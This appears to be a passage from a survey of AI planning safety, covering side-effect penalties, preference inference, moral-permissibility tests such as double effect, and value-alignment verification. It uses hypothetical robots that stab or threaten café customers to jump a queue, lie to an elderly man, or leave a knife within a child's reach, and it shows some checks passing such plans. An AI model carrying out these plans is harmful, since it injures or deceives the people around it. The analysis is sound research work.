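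A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal from s₀ but cannot reach it from sₙ. The modeller lists the goals each agent might have and gives each goal a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. If every weight is 1, the direct route scores 3 and the cleaning plan scores 1. If each weight is instead the probability that a particular agent acts next and has that goal, the plan with the lowest score is least likely to obstruct the next agent.

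An agent that can still reach its goal may have to change how it gets there. A policy specifies an action for some or all states. A plan has a policy side effect if an agent following its policy would have reached its goal from s₀ but would fail from sₙ. The cleaning plan scores 2 on this measure because the wood is still out of reach and the raccoon's original path to the fountain is still oily. A plan that blocks a goal also blocks every policy that would have reached it, but a plan can block policies without blocking any goals.

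This distinction helps with the coffee queue. Suppose the model includes the customers' actions, each customer wants coffee, injured customers cannot order, and anyone who leaves the queue can rejoin it. The attack then blocks two goals, while the threat blocks none because both customers can come back later. But if each customer's policy is to stay in line and order when their turn comes, the threat blocks two policies and waiting blocks none. The modeller has to describe what the customers are trying to do, which is probably easier than anticipating every way the robot might get past them.

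These scores do not help in the kitchen example because they only count lost abilities. At the start, the robot is holding the knife, so the child cannot get it. If the robot leaves the knife on the table, nobody loses an ability, but the child can now get the knife. Klassen and colleagues treat changes that advance other agents' goals as positive side effects. This is reasonable for a raccoon and a fountain, but wrong when the change lets a toddler get a knife.

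### Finding the plan with the lowest penalty

Klassen and colleagues do not write a new planner for any of this. They translate each problem into one with action costs, which existing planners can solve. The translation for changed fluents works as follows:

1. The planner chooses ordinary actions, all of which are free, until the original goal is true.
2. It then takes a special action called "end", after which no ordinary action is possible.
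3. For each fluent outside the goal, it must take one of two bookkeeping actions. One is free and is possible only if the fluent has its starting value. The other costs 1 and is possible only if the value has changed.
4. The new goal is true once the planner has done this for every such fluent.

The plan with the lowest total penalty for the new problem therefore contains the plan with the fewest side effects for the old one. Because ordinary actions add no penalty, the planner will take a detour of any length to avoid changing one more fluent.

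The translation for policies replaces the fluents in step 3 with the policies on the modeller's list. The free action is possible only if the policy can still reach its goal, and the other action has a cost equal to the policy's weight. To find out when a policy still works, the program starts from the other agent's goal and goes backwards through that agent's plan, working out what must be true before each action.

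To check goals, the planner saves a copy of the state once the truck has reached the factory. It then searches for a route the beaver could take to the tree. Whether or not it finds one, it restores the saved state before trying the next goal. It adds the weight of each goal it gives up on to the plan's penalty. In effect, the planner has to solve the other agents' problems as well as its own.

The experiments used the truck problem and adapted versions of three standard domains, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles, and hoists store crates. Over the ten distinct problems, the totals in Klassen and colleagues' results are:

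| What the planner minimised | Policies blocked, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the ordinary task | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | 11 | not given |
| Blocked goals | not given | 1 |

Minimising the number of changed fluents made little difference to the other agents. In one tile-painting problem it hurt them, because the plan changed 2 fluents instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Targeting policies or goals directly worked much better, although Klassen and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the domains. They also chose the other agents' goals by hand.

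The computation is slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second or less per problem, while minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. Objects that have nothing to do with the task slow it down further, and a real kitchen is full of them. Adding two duplicates of every object in a storage problem raised the time to minimise changed fluents from 7 seconds to 163.5.

The scores are also limited to what another agent can do immediately after the plan. They leave out longer sequences of goals, as well as agents that act at the same time as the robot. The café customers are in the room while the robot acts, so the scores for the queue above simplify the situation.

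### Models learned from data

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that people will specify goals less completely when planning models are learned from data. An engineer who builds a model by hand usually writes the goal at the same time and has to think about the situation in some detail. Someone who uses a learned model may not know that it has a fluent for broken vases, or how small an object must be to count as "small". Learned models may also attract more untrained users, who expect a robot to understand unstated social norms as another person would.

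The richer descriptions in such models could also help a planner detect side effects. If a program has learned that driving leaks oil and that oil blocks animals, a planner can take this into account even if the user mentioned only the factory. For this to work, the learning program would have to record more effects than the immediate task requires, and the paper calls for research on this. It is a position paper without experiments, and its example truck model was built by hand. The coffee queue also gives some reason for caution, because the simple count did worse after the model gained a fluent. A larger vocabulary is more useful when the test can separate changes that matter from those that don't.

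Some side effects are changes in what people know. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith mention a household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards. Nothing is broken, but the person no longer knows where anything is. Their planner can include preferences for each agent to have true beliefs, and it searches for a plan that satisfies as many of these preferences as possible.

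In one test, eight agents each began with a secret and could move around and make announcements. At most 64 of the preferences for true beliefs could be satisfied together, and the planner found a plan that satisfied 60. That plan had 32 actions, compared with 7 for a plan that only reached the goal. In the kitchen, a preference like this would give the robot a reason to tell the cook that the knife is now in the drawer, if it can. But if the robot had a preference for every belief of every person in a house, it could spend most of its time making announcements.

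### When people want the change

The main objection to penalising change is that people often want changes they didn't ask for. Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms where the robot had to reach a purple door. In one room, a toy train ran around a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. A robot penalised for any difference from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. Klassen and colleagues point out that this kind of failure is less noticeable in classical planning, where nothing moves unless the robot acts.

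The second room had a train that could not break but needed batteries from a supply that nobody restocked. Alice, the person in the room, wanted the train to keep running. The robot's instructions included this goal in the easy version but covered only the door in the hard version. Shah and colleagues tried the penalty for any difference and a second penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be if the robot did nothing. Both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect. In the easy version, the robot put a battery in the train only if the penalty was small. In the hard version, it let the train stop under both penalties.

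Shah and colleagues' remedy is to infer what people want from how they have left the room. The robot assumes that Alice has been acting there for some time, and it considers different sets of wishes that she might have. Each set is a list of weights, written θ, for features such as broken vases or a running train. For each θ, the robot calculates how likely Alice was to leave the room in the state s₀ in which it finds it:

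p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every possible past that ends in s₀.

The calculation assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her wishes well but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, after allowing for a prior assumption about the weights. It then acts on a weighted sum of the wishes it inferred and its instructions.

In the battery room, one of the two original batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The robot put in the remaining battery and succeeded in both versions. It also avoided the vase in a room where Alice could easily have broken one but had not.

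The method failed with a vase that Alice had no reason to walk past. When the robot knew where she had started, no sensible route of hers went near the vase, so finding it unbroken gave no evidence about her wishes, and the robot walked straight through it. Both simpler penalties protected the vase. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and this was enough to make it avoid the vase. A robot will usually have this uncertainty, so the failure may be less common than the example suggests.

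More generally, a room contains evidence about a wish only if people could have left the room different. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the method would not infer that they want it. By contrast, a family uses its knives every day and could leave them anywhere, so a robot that finds all but one in a closed drawer has some evidence about where the last one belongs.

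These experiments used tiny worlds where the robot already knew the effects of every action and researchers had chosen the features. The method can also give the robot extra work. In another test, the robot saw apples in a basket and started harvesting more. The researchers intended this, but they note that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. Asking Alice would settle many of these cases, though it would annoy her a little.

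### How much people tolerate

People are sometimes willing to tolerate a robot's side effects. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people about mild side effects and analysed 180 responses for each of two settings. About 77% would tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For a self-driving car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs.

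Some participants would tolerate even the wet wall only up to a point. About 52% said it would not affect their trust in the robot, while 34% said it might if the problem continued. Most would help, with 74% willing to put up a protective sheet. The participants were over 30 and were answering about imagined robots, so the percentages may not apply to people who live with a real one. Still, the answers suggest that a robot that treats every splash as a failure is stricter than most owners would want.

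*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) builds this tolerance into the robot's choice of actions. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. If avoiding the rug makes the job take ten times as long, the owner may prefer a dirty rug. The method therefore puts the task first and allows some slack, which is how far performance may fall below the best possible to reduce side effects. The robot learns about the side effects from feedback and avoids them as far as the slack allows. The limit on slack prevents the endless detours in Klassen and colleagues' planner.

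The same method would be dangerous in the coffee queue. The shortest plan has 5 actions, so a slack of 25% allows at most 6. This limit rules out waiting, which takes 8 actions, but allows threatening both customers, which takes 6. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend their method for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so a café robot would still need a strict rule against harming or threatening anyone.

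## Judging a plan by moral principles

Suppose a robot vacuums the living room while a visitor is trying to read. The noise disturbs her, but the floor needs cleaning. Now suppose the robot needs to move her chair, so it vacuums around her feet until she leaves. The noise disturbs her as much in both cases, so a rule against disturbing visitors treats the two plans alike, and a count of side effects includes the disturbance once for each. Most people would still find the second plan worse because it uses her discomfort to get the chair.

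The best argument for testing plans against moral principles is that lists of forbidden states and penalties don't capture the purpose a harm serves in the plan. A list records only whether the harm occurs, and a penalty records only how much it matters.

Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, yet many people accept switching the trolley but not pushing the man. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites experiments with many participants whose choices fitted this distinction whatever their ethical views. It also cites a study in which people judged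 such situations differently when the actor was a robot, so the evidence about human actors may not fully apply to robots.

### Principles as tests

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019; journal version 2020) turn several moral principles into tests that a program can run on a finished plan. The modeller first gives each action and each fact a value u, which is negative for morally bad ones, zero for neutral ones and positive for good ones. The value of a state is the sum of the values of all the facts true in it. A harm is a fact with a negative value.

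The simplest test comes from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. A plan passes when

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i from 1 to n.

If the modeller marks the act of threatening people as bad, this in effect bans the act by name. The plan that threatens people in the queue then fails, even though it ends in the same state as waiting.

The utilitarian test considers only results. A plan passes when

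u(sₙ) ≥ u(s) for every state s that is reachable from s₀.

This is very demanding because s can be any reachable state, including states unrelated to the task. If the robot could also water a wilting plant, and the modeller gives that any positive value, a plan that only fetches coffee fails.

The do-no-harm test asks whether the robot caused a harm. A plan passes when

for every harm h that is true in sₙ, h is also true at the end of every version of the plan that leaves out one or more actions.

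To check whether a robot's actions caused an outcome, the program replaces the chosen actions with doing nothing and simulates the plan again. If a later action has become impossible, the program skips it and continues. It has to test combinations of actions as well as single ones. For example, if a robot leaves two taps running and either alone would flood the kitchen, the kitchen still floods when the program replaces only one of those actions. The program has to replace both to find that the robot caused the flood.

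A stricter version, named after Asimov, rejects a plan if any other plan would have avoided one of the harms in sₙ. This means a robot must also prevent harms it did not cause. No plan passes in either trolley case, because each death is avoidable by choosing the other option.

The test for harm as a means keeps all the actions and removes one of their effects:

h is a means to the goal fact g if g is true in sₙ, but false at the end of some version of the plan in which one or more actions no longer have h as an effect.

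A plan fails if any harm in sₙ is a means to part of the goal. The program again has to try combinations. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if only one goes out, so the program has to remove the light from both to discover that the light was a means.

The principle of double effect combines several of these ideas to decide when someone may do good at the cost of some harm. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes it in a written constitution for an AI agent. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan must meet five conditions:

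1. None of its actions is intrinsically bad.
2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. No harm is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has a positive total value.

The tests for harm check only the final state. A plan in which a robot injures a customer and then heals the wound would pass them, although it would violate a dont-disturb rule. As with the threat, the modeller can make such a plan fail the tests by adding a fact that permanently records the injury.

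### The coffee queue, modelled twice

In the original coffee model, the attack has two separate effects. It injures the customer, and it takes the customer out of the queue. To find out whether the injury is a means, the program deletes the injury and simulates the plan again. The customer still leaves the queue and the robot still gets its coffee, so the injury is not a means.

A modeller could just as reasonably have written that customers leave because they are hurt:

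```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?c - customer)
  :precondition (and (holding-knife) (ahead ?c))
  :effect (injured ?c))

(:event leave
  :parameters (?c - customer)
  :precondition (and (injured ?c) (ahead ?c))
  :effect (not (ahead ?c)))
```

The event happens automatically as soon as its precondition is true. If the program now deletes the injury, the customer stays in the queue and the robot cannot order, so the injury is a means and the plan fails.

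The 5-action plan produces the same sequence of states in both models, because the customer leaves in the same step as the attack. A plan validator, a rule about injury and a count of changed fluents each give the same result for both models. The table shows the results of the moral tests if coffee is worth 1, each injury is worth −10 and everything else, including the attack itself, is worth 0.

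| Test | Wait | Attack, two separate effects | Attack, customers leave because hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically bad action | passes | passes | passes |
| Best reachable outcome | passes | fails | fails |
| No harm caused | passes | fails | fails |
| No avoidable harm | passes | fails | fails |
| No harm as a means | passes | passes | fails |
| Double effect | passes | fails condition 5 | fails conditions 4 and 5 |

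With separate effects, only condition 5 rules out the attack under double effect. This protection is weak because the total includes every good fact that is true at the end, even those unrelated to the plan. In their trolley examples, Lindner and colleagues give a positive value to staying alive. If the modeller similarly values each unhurt person at 10, and two baristas are behind the counter, the final state is worth 1 + 20 − 20 = 1, so the plan that stabs two customers meets all five conditions.

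Marking the attack as intrinsically bad fixes this in both models, but that is again a ban by name.

The means test also misses harms when either of two would be enough to produce the result the plan needs. Suppose the attack both injures and frightens customers, and either harm would make them leave. If the program deletes one harm, the other still makes them leave, so neither counts as a means. A plan that fails the test when the attack only injures customers therefore passes when the attack also frightens them.

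### The problem of closeness

Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot raised it in the 1967 essay that also introduced the trolley problem. In one of her examples, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. If they used it, almost nobody would accept that they intended only to clear the opening and merely foresaw the man's death, because blowing someone up is too close to killing him. A defender of double effect therefore has to say how closely a harm must be tied to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

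In a planning model, the modeller's choice of facts settles whether a harm counts as a means, possibly without the modeller noticing. Lindner and colleagues' footbridge model uses a single fact for the large man being dead and on the track. Deleting that fact lets the trolley through, so his death counts as a means. If the model had separate facts for his being on the track and his being dead, the program could delete the death and leave his body in the trolley's path. The five would survive, so the push would pass the means test. It would still fail double effect, but only because the modeller marked pushing as bad.

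A more accurate model does not necessarily improve the judgment. In a real café, customers would probably run from anyone waving a knife, even if the knife touched no one. The model with separate effects, in which the injury is not a means, may therefore be closer to the truth. But that would not make the attack more acceptable to the people in the café.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) instead tests whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted the same way. Killing rival candidates to secure a job fails, because it would not work if the rivals were doing it too. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it. The paper argues that existing methods either forbid surgery as a harm or need a person to write in an exception. The test would also rule out attacking or threatening people in the queue, since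 whoever was behind the robot would do the same to it. But somebody still has to write down what would happen if everyone acted that way, including, in the job example, that murder gets the killer the job only if nobody murders the killer.

### Intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect represents intentions directly, using a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action must not be forbidden. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. The benefit must also be large enough:

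the total value of the facts the action makes true, minus the total value of the facts it makes false, summed over each moment up to a chosen horizon, must exceed a threshold γ.

This sum leaves out facts the action did not change, so the unhurt baristas could not offset the injuries. A further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, proved too hard to formalise and was left for later work.

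An example with two self-driving cars shows why intentions matter. Each car must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect. A checker therefore needs to know the system's intentions as well as its actions. A classical planner has an explicit goal, so its intention is known. Most language-model planners reveal only their actions, so a checker can at most ask for their intentions and trust the answer.

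They also define a means differently. Their program removes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. This worked in their two trolley simulations, where the program allowed the switch and rejected the push. In the coffee queue it gives the wrong answer. To test whether customer 1's injury is a means, the program would delete everything about customer 1, including the fact that customer 1 is in the queue. The robot would then have one fewer person in its way and would still get its coffee, so the injury would count as a side effect in both models. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and give the example of someone hitting a window with a bat. The window is part of both the blow and the breakage, so removing it reveals little about what caused what.

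### Checking a long plan

The tests differ greatly in how much computation they need. Lindner and colleagues prove the following results for the worst case:

| Test | Complexity | What a checker may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically bad action | linear in the plan's length | read the plan once |
| No harm caused; no harm as a means; double effect | co-NP-complete | try every combination of omitted actions or effects |
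| Best reachable outcome; no avoidable harm | PSPACE-complete | solve new planning problems |

If a test is co-NP-complete, confirming that a plan fails is easy once someone has pointed out the right combination. Confirming that it passes is harder, because the checker has to rule out every combination, and no known method avoids exponential growth in all cases. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 versions that leave something out, which is 31 for the attack on the queue but over a billion for a plan with 30 actions. A computer simulating a billion versions per second would need about 13 days for 50 actions and 37 years for 60.

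Many plans will be much easier to check for harm used as a means, because only the actions that produce the harm matter. In the coffee queue, each injury comes from a single action, so the program needs just one deletion per customer.

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding a plan is one of them. To prove their result for the utilitarian test, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add a reward that the robot can collect only by solving it. A plan that ignores the reward is then impermissible exactly when the problem has a solution, so judging the plan is as hard as planning. An ordinary validator is useful partly because simulating a plan takes far less work than finding one, an advantage the utilitarian test lacks.

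*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) shows how fast the search grows even for a program that can instantly look up how good each result is. If order matters and no action repeats, 4 available actions give 64 possible plans, and 10 give almost 10 million. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) lists relative technical tractability among the reasons deontology looks attractive for AI. The linear-time test supports this, but the modeller has already done the hard part by deciding which actions are bad. Stenseke similarly argues that following legal rules is harder than it looks, because it depends on courts to interpret the rules and police to enforce them.

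### Explaining why one plan is worse

These tests can also give reasons for rejecting a plan that an ordinary validator passes. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that looks after an elderly man named Frank and tries to get him to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will scrap it if he doesn't stay healthy. A person who sees the plan to lie can ask about begging instead. The system adds begging to the model as a constraint, finds a new plan and tests both plans. It then explains that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

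In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's judgements. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 responses, excluding those from people who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement about switching the trolley, with a reason based on one of three principles, and then predicted what the robot would say about the footbridge. Participants who had read the utilitarian reason were more likely to expect the robot to approve of the push than those who had read the deontological one. The robot had approved of the switch in both cases, so participants must have used the reason as well as the verdict. Adding a comparison with the other option made no statistically significant difference. The study used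 only one pair of dilemmas and did not test double effect, whose five conditions would be harder to explain.

### The knife and the child

The tests are much less useful in the kitchen example. Neither moving to the table nor putting down a knife is intrinsically bad, and nobody is hurt in any state of the plan. The plan that leaves the knife near the child therefore causes no harm, uses no harm as a means and ends in a state as good as any other. Double effect is even less helpful, because condition 2 rejects both the table and the drawer if putting down the knife is a morally neutral goal, and both plans pass if the goal is good.

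The modeller can mark "a knife is within the child's reach" as a harm. The do-no-harm test then rejects a plan to put the knife on the table, because the knife would not be there if the robot had not put it down. If the knife was already there, the test lets the robot leave it, as a dont-disturb rule does, but the stricter version named after Asimov requires the robot to move it. The tests can assign responsibility only for hazards that the modeller has identified.

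Lindner and colleagues' models also allow events after the robot's last action, so the modeller could add one in which the child takes the knife and gets hurt. But these events are deterministic, so a knife on the table either always or never injures the child, depending on whether the modeller includes the event. In reality there is only a risk. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their system cannot handle uncertainty either.

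Adding probabilities raises the moral question of how to weigh risk. Suppose a child's injury is worth −1,000 and its chance is 2% with the knife on the table and 0.1% with the knife in the drawer. The expected values are −20 and −1, so a robot that compares averages chooses the drawer. A robot that compares worst cases sees no difference, because the child could be hurt either way. A robot forbidden to create any chance of harm cannot use either place. As Stenseke points out, averages and worst cases take about the same time to compute but can lead to morally different choices.

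### When principles conflict

One objection is that reasonable principles can conflict. If begging does not work on Frank, the utilitarian test may require the lie that the deontological test forbids. The programs can report both verdicts but cannot determine which one to follow.

One option is to rank the principles in advance, as Weld and Etzioni did when they put safety above orders. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a system by Dennis and colleagues that ranks a whole set of principles. If every plan violates at least one principle, the system chooses the least unethical plan. This always produces an answer, but people who disagree about the principles will probably disagree about the ranking too.

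Another reply is to let the user choose the moral principle. In an example from Krarup and colleagues' 2022 paper, a railway conductor asks why the system would not divert a train to save five people. The system explains that diverting it would violate the do-no-harm principle. The conductor asks again under utilitarianism, agrees with the answer and pulls the lever. Choosing the principle may help someone think through a hard case, but a user who keeps changing it until the plan passes can get almost any plan approved.

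Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, let a person settle conflicts for each task separately. They argue that the same principle can require different actions in different situations. For example, a self-driving car might be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut to get a passenger to hospital, but not on a leisure trip. Their prototype works in four steps:

1. The user supplies the PDDL files and some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy.
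2. A language model drafts specific rules and gives its reasons. The user edits them and rates the importance of each moral feature from 1 to 5.
3. The language model turns the rules into code, which the user reviews.
4. The system converts the code into action costs for a classical planner and shows the resulting plan next to one made without the rules.

In an earlier evaluation of the method, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Because the rules become costs, a long enough detour can outweigh even the highest rating, as with preferences in PDDL3. Users also have to be able to read planning code to check it, and Zhong and colleagues admit that most of the system's intended users probably can't.

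## Comparing the plan with what a person wants

Most people can't review planning code, but they can usually tell whether they want a plan once someone describes it. A parent doesn't need to know the term "beneficence" to tell a robot to keep a knife away from a child. We defined a wanted plan earlier as one that the people it affects would accept if they understood it, so the most direct way to check a plan is to compare it with those people's preferences or ask them.

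Rules, penalties and principles can only approximate what a person wants, because the right plan depends on the person, as with the cook who still needed the knife. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that could already complete its tasks and then learned to do them the way its user preferred, picking up a cup by the handle and a bag of chips by the corner. No safety rule or moral principle would have specified which grip to use. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, describes human verdicts as the closest to the intended task and available for any task.

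### Testing the robot's preferences

Asking someone about every plan would take up a lot of their time. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose testing the robot once instead, as an examiner tests a driver. They treat a person's values as a score for each state of the world:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each feature φ measures something about the state, such as whether the robot is in water, and the weight w is how much the person likes or dislikes it. A robot is aligned with that person within a tolerance ε when

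V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

V*(s) is the highest expected total score any policy can earn from s onwards, and V(s) is the expected total for the robot's own policy. Both totals use the person's weights. If ε is 0, the robot always does as well as possible by that person's standards.

The robot's own weights need not match the person's. Doubling all of them, for instance, would change none of its decisions. The robot only has to prefer the right actions, which gives a condition on its weights w′. In each state s, the tester takes an action a that is best for the person and an action b that is not. Φ(s, a) is the list of feature totals to expect if the robot starts with a and then follows the person's best policy. The robot is exactly aligned if

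w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0 for every such s, a and b.

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. Weights pass the test if they lie in all the half-spaces. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a program can remove them to shorten the test.

The inequality is strict to exclude robots with no preference between policies. If all of a robot's weights are 0, every policy gets the same score, including the person's favourite, so the robot would satisfy the condition with ≥ in place of >, even though it could do anything.

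The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask:

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | Can the test prove exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| the robot's weights | 1 | yes |
| its score for particular states | at most k, the number of features | yes |
| the values it assigns to states and actions | at most k(d + 1), if an action has at most d possible next states | yes |
| which of two courses of action it prefers | depends on the task; 2 in the example below | yes |
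| what it would do in a particular state | depends on the method | no |

Asking what the robot would do cannot prove exact alignment because a robot indifferent between two actions may choose the right one during the test and the wrong one later. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which states to ask about when a robot can answer only this kind of question. The most accurate method chose states along informative routes and was nearly perfect on random grids.

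In the island example, a robot crosses a grid where reaching the green square adds 50 to its score, each white square subtracts 1, and each blue square, which is water, subtracts 50. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot on this grid, if the assumptions below hold. The robot must prefer going to the green square over visiting more white squares, and it must prefer white squares to water.

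People rarely know their own weights. Brown and colleagues therefore used a program that asked which of two drives in a simulator was better and estimated the weights from the answers. The program then chose some of the comparisons as the test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 comparisons collected. In an initial pilot, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate. Real people may answer less consistently, but a single pilot can't show why accuracy fell.

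The proofs assume that the robot and the person share the same features, and that the robot acts rationally on its weights. If the robot has no feature for a knife within a child's reach, its weights can't represent how bad that is. Brown and colleagues reply that newer robots can detect when they can't explain a person's input and ask about the missing feature. The rationality assumption matters most for a language-model planner, because its answers to test questions may not come from the same process as its plans.

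### The knife with numbers

In the kitchen example, suppose that each action costs 1 and leaving the knife within the child's reach costs h. The plans score

table: −2 − h

drawer: −4.

The drawer plan is better only if h is greater than 2. h might be 1,000 for a parent but 0 for someone who lives alone, in which case the two extra actions would be a waste of time.

One comparison shows which side of the line a robot is on. The drawer plan has two more actions than the table plan and one fewer reachable knife. If the robot also counts each action as −1 and a reachable knife as −h′, the half-space condition becomes

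−2 + h′ > 0.

A robot that prefers the drawer has an h′ above 2. Its preference matches the parent's but would fail a test written for the person who lives alone.

The tolerance allows for small disagreements. If h is 2.5, a robot that leaves the knife on the table scores half a point less than the best plan, so it passes a test with a tolerance of 1. If h is 1,000, it scores 998 points less and fails.

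But the comparison doesn't measure how heavily the robot penalizes leaving the knife on the table. A robot with an h′ of 3 passes the parent's test in this kitchen. If the drawer is locked and fetching the key takes five more actions, the robot scores the drawer plan −9 and the table plan −5, so it leaves the knife on the table. The parent would score that plan −1,002. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and scores, but only if the tester can design the test environments and see the robot's whole policy in each one. A family that buys a robot is unlikely to be able to do this.

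The test also goes out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, warns that a system aligned today will not stay aligned forever. In the kitchen, h falls as the child grows up and rises again when a younger cousin visits.

### Goals based on a wrong picture of the robot

People word a goal according to how they imagine the robot will behave. Having them state and approve the goal before the robot plans might seem simpler, but the goal can leave out things they care about. Nobody tells a robot not to harm other customers if it hasn't occurred to them that it could attack anyone.

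*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good leaves but didn't ask for them. They did describe how they expected the robot to do the job: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan, but the plan still contains information about what the person wants.

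The method uses two models, one of what the robot can really do and one of what the person believes it can do. The robot simulates the person's plan in the second model to find the final state that the person expects. Then

stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ expected final state,

where ⊆ means that every fact on the left is also on the right. A stated goal is misaligned if some plan that the robot can carry out achieves it without achieving the true goal.

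Asking "is that all you want?" would not help much, since people leave out facts that they cannot imagine being otherwise. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify tea made with water, though anyone could answer a question about it. Their robot therefore asks about particular facts:

1. If the robot cannot achieve even the stated goal, it reports that there is no plan.
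2. If it can achieve every fact in the expected final state, it does so and asks nothing.
3. Otherwise, it asks whether the person cares about a particular fact. If they do, it adds the fact to the goal and checks that the goal is still possible. If they don't, it drops the fact and checks whether it can now achieve all the others.
4. It stops when it has a plan that must satisfy the true goal or knows that there isn't one.

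The robot chooses its questions partly by estimating how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

p(f) ∝ e^(−β|C − C_f|).

C is the length of the person's plan, and C_f is the length of the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and f in the person's model. Setting β higher assumes a more rational person. Suppose the ladder plan has 5 actions and β is 1. If getting good leaves also takes 5 actions, wanting them fully explains the effort, and they get a relative weight of 1. If leaving the ladder beside the cupboard takes only 4, it gets 0.37. Using the ladder also takes 5, so the robot can't tell from the plan whether the person wants good tea or wants the ladder used for its own sake, and it has to ask. In the full example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average.

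Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one fact from each goal and randomly removing preconditions and effects to create the mistaken person's model. In 13 problems the robot needed no questions. The method saved little in block-stacking problems, and in one case the robot asked 5.9 questions when there were 7 facts to ask about. The worst case took 29.3 questions on average, which is far too many for one errand. A program answered all the questions, and real misunderstandings are unlikely to be random.

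In the coffee queue, the person expects the robot to stand in line. The expected final state includes a coffee for the robot, no injuries and the knife on the counter. Waiting achieves all of this, so the robot can rule out the attack without asking the person. However, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that people care only about the final state, so threatening the customers and then putting the knife back would also be acceptable unless the model records the threat.

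### When no score is right for both models

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the argument from goals to scores. A supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is wrong about which switch leads there. The robot can do nothing after pressing a switch, so the supervisor can only attach scores to the presses. Any score that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state.

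This is a problem for methods that try to recover a person's one true set of weights, because no single set works in both models here. The supervisor's expectation about where the robot will end up stays the same. Mechergui and Sreedharan write an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. The frequency must be 0 for a forbidden state and more than 0 for a required state. A score is misspecified if at least one of the robot's best policies under that score breaks an expectation.

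The robot can use the score to work out which states the person may want to forbid or require. It first finds all the policies that would be best if the person's model were correct. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that any of these policies visits, or they would have chosen a different score. A required state must appear in all of them. The robot then looks for a policy that, in its own model, avoids every state that may be forbidden and visits every state that may be required. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict.

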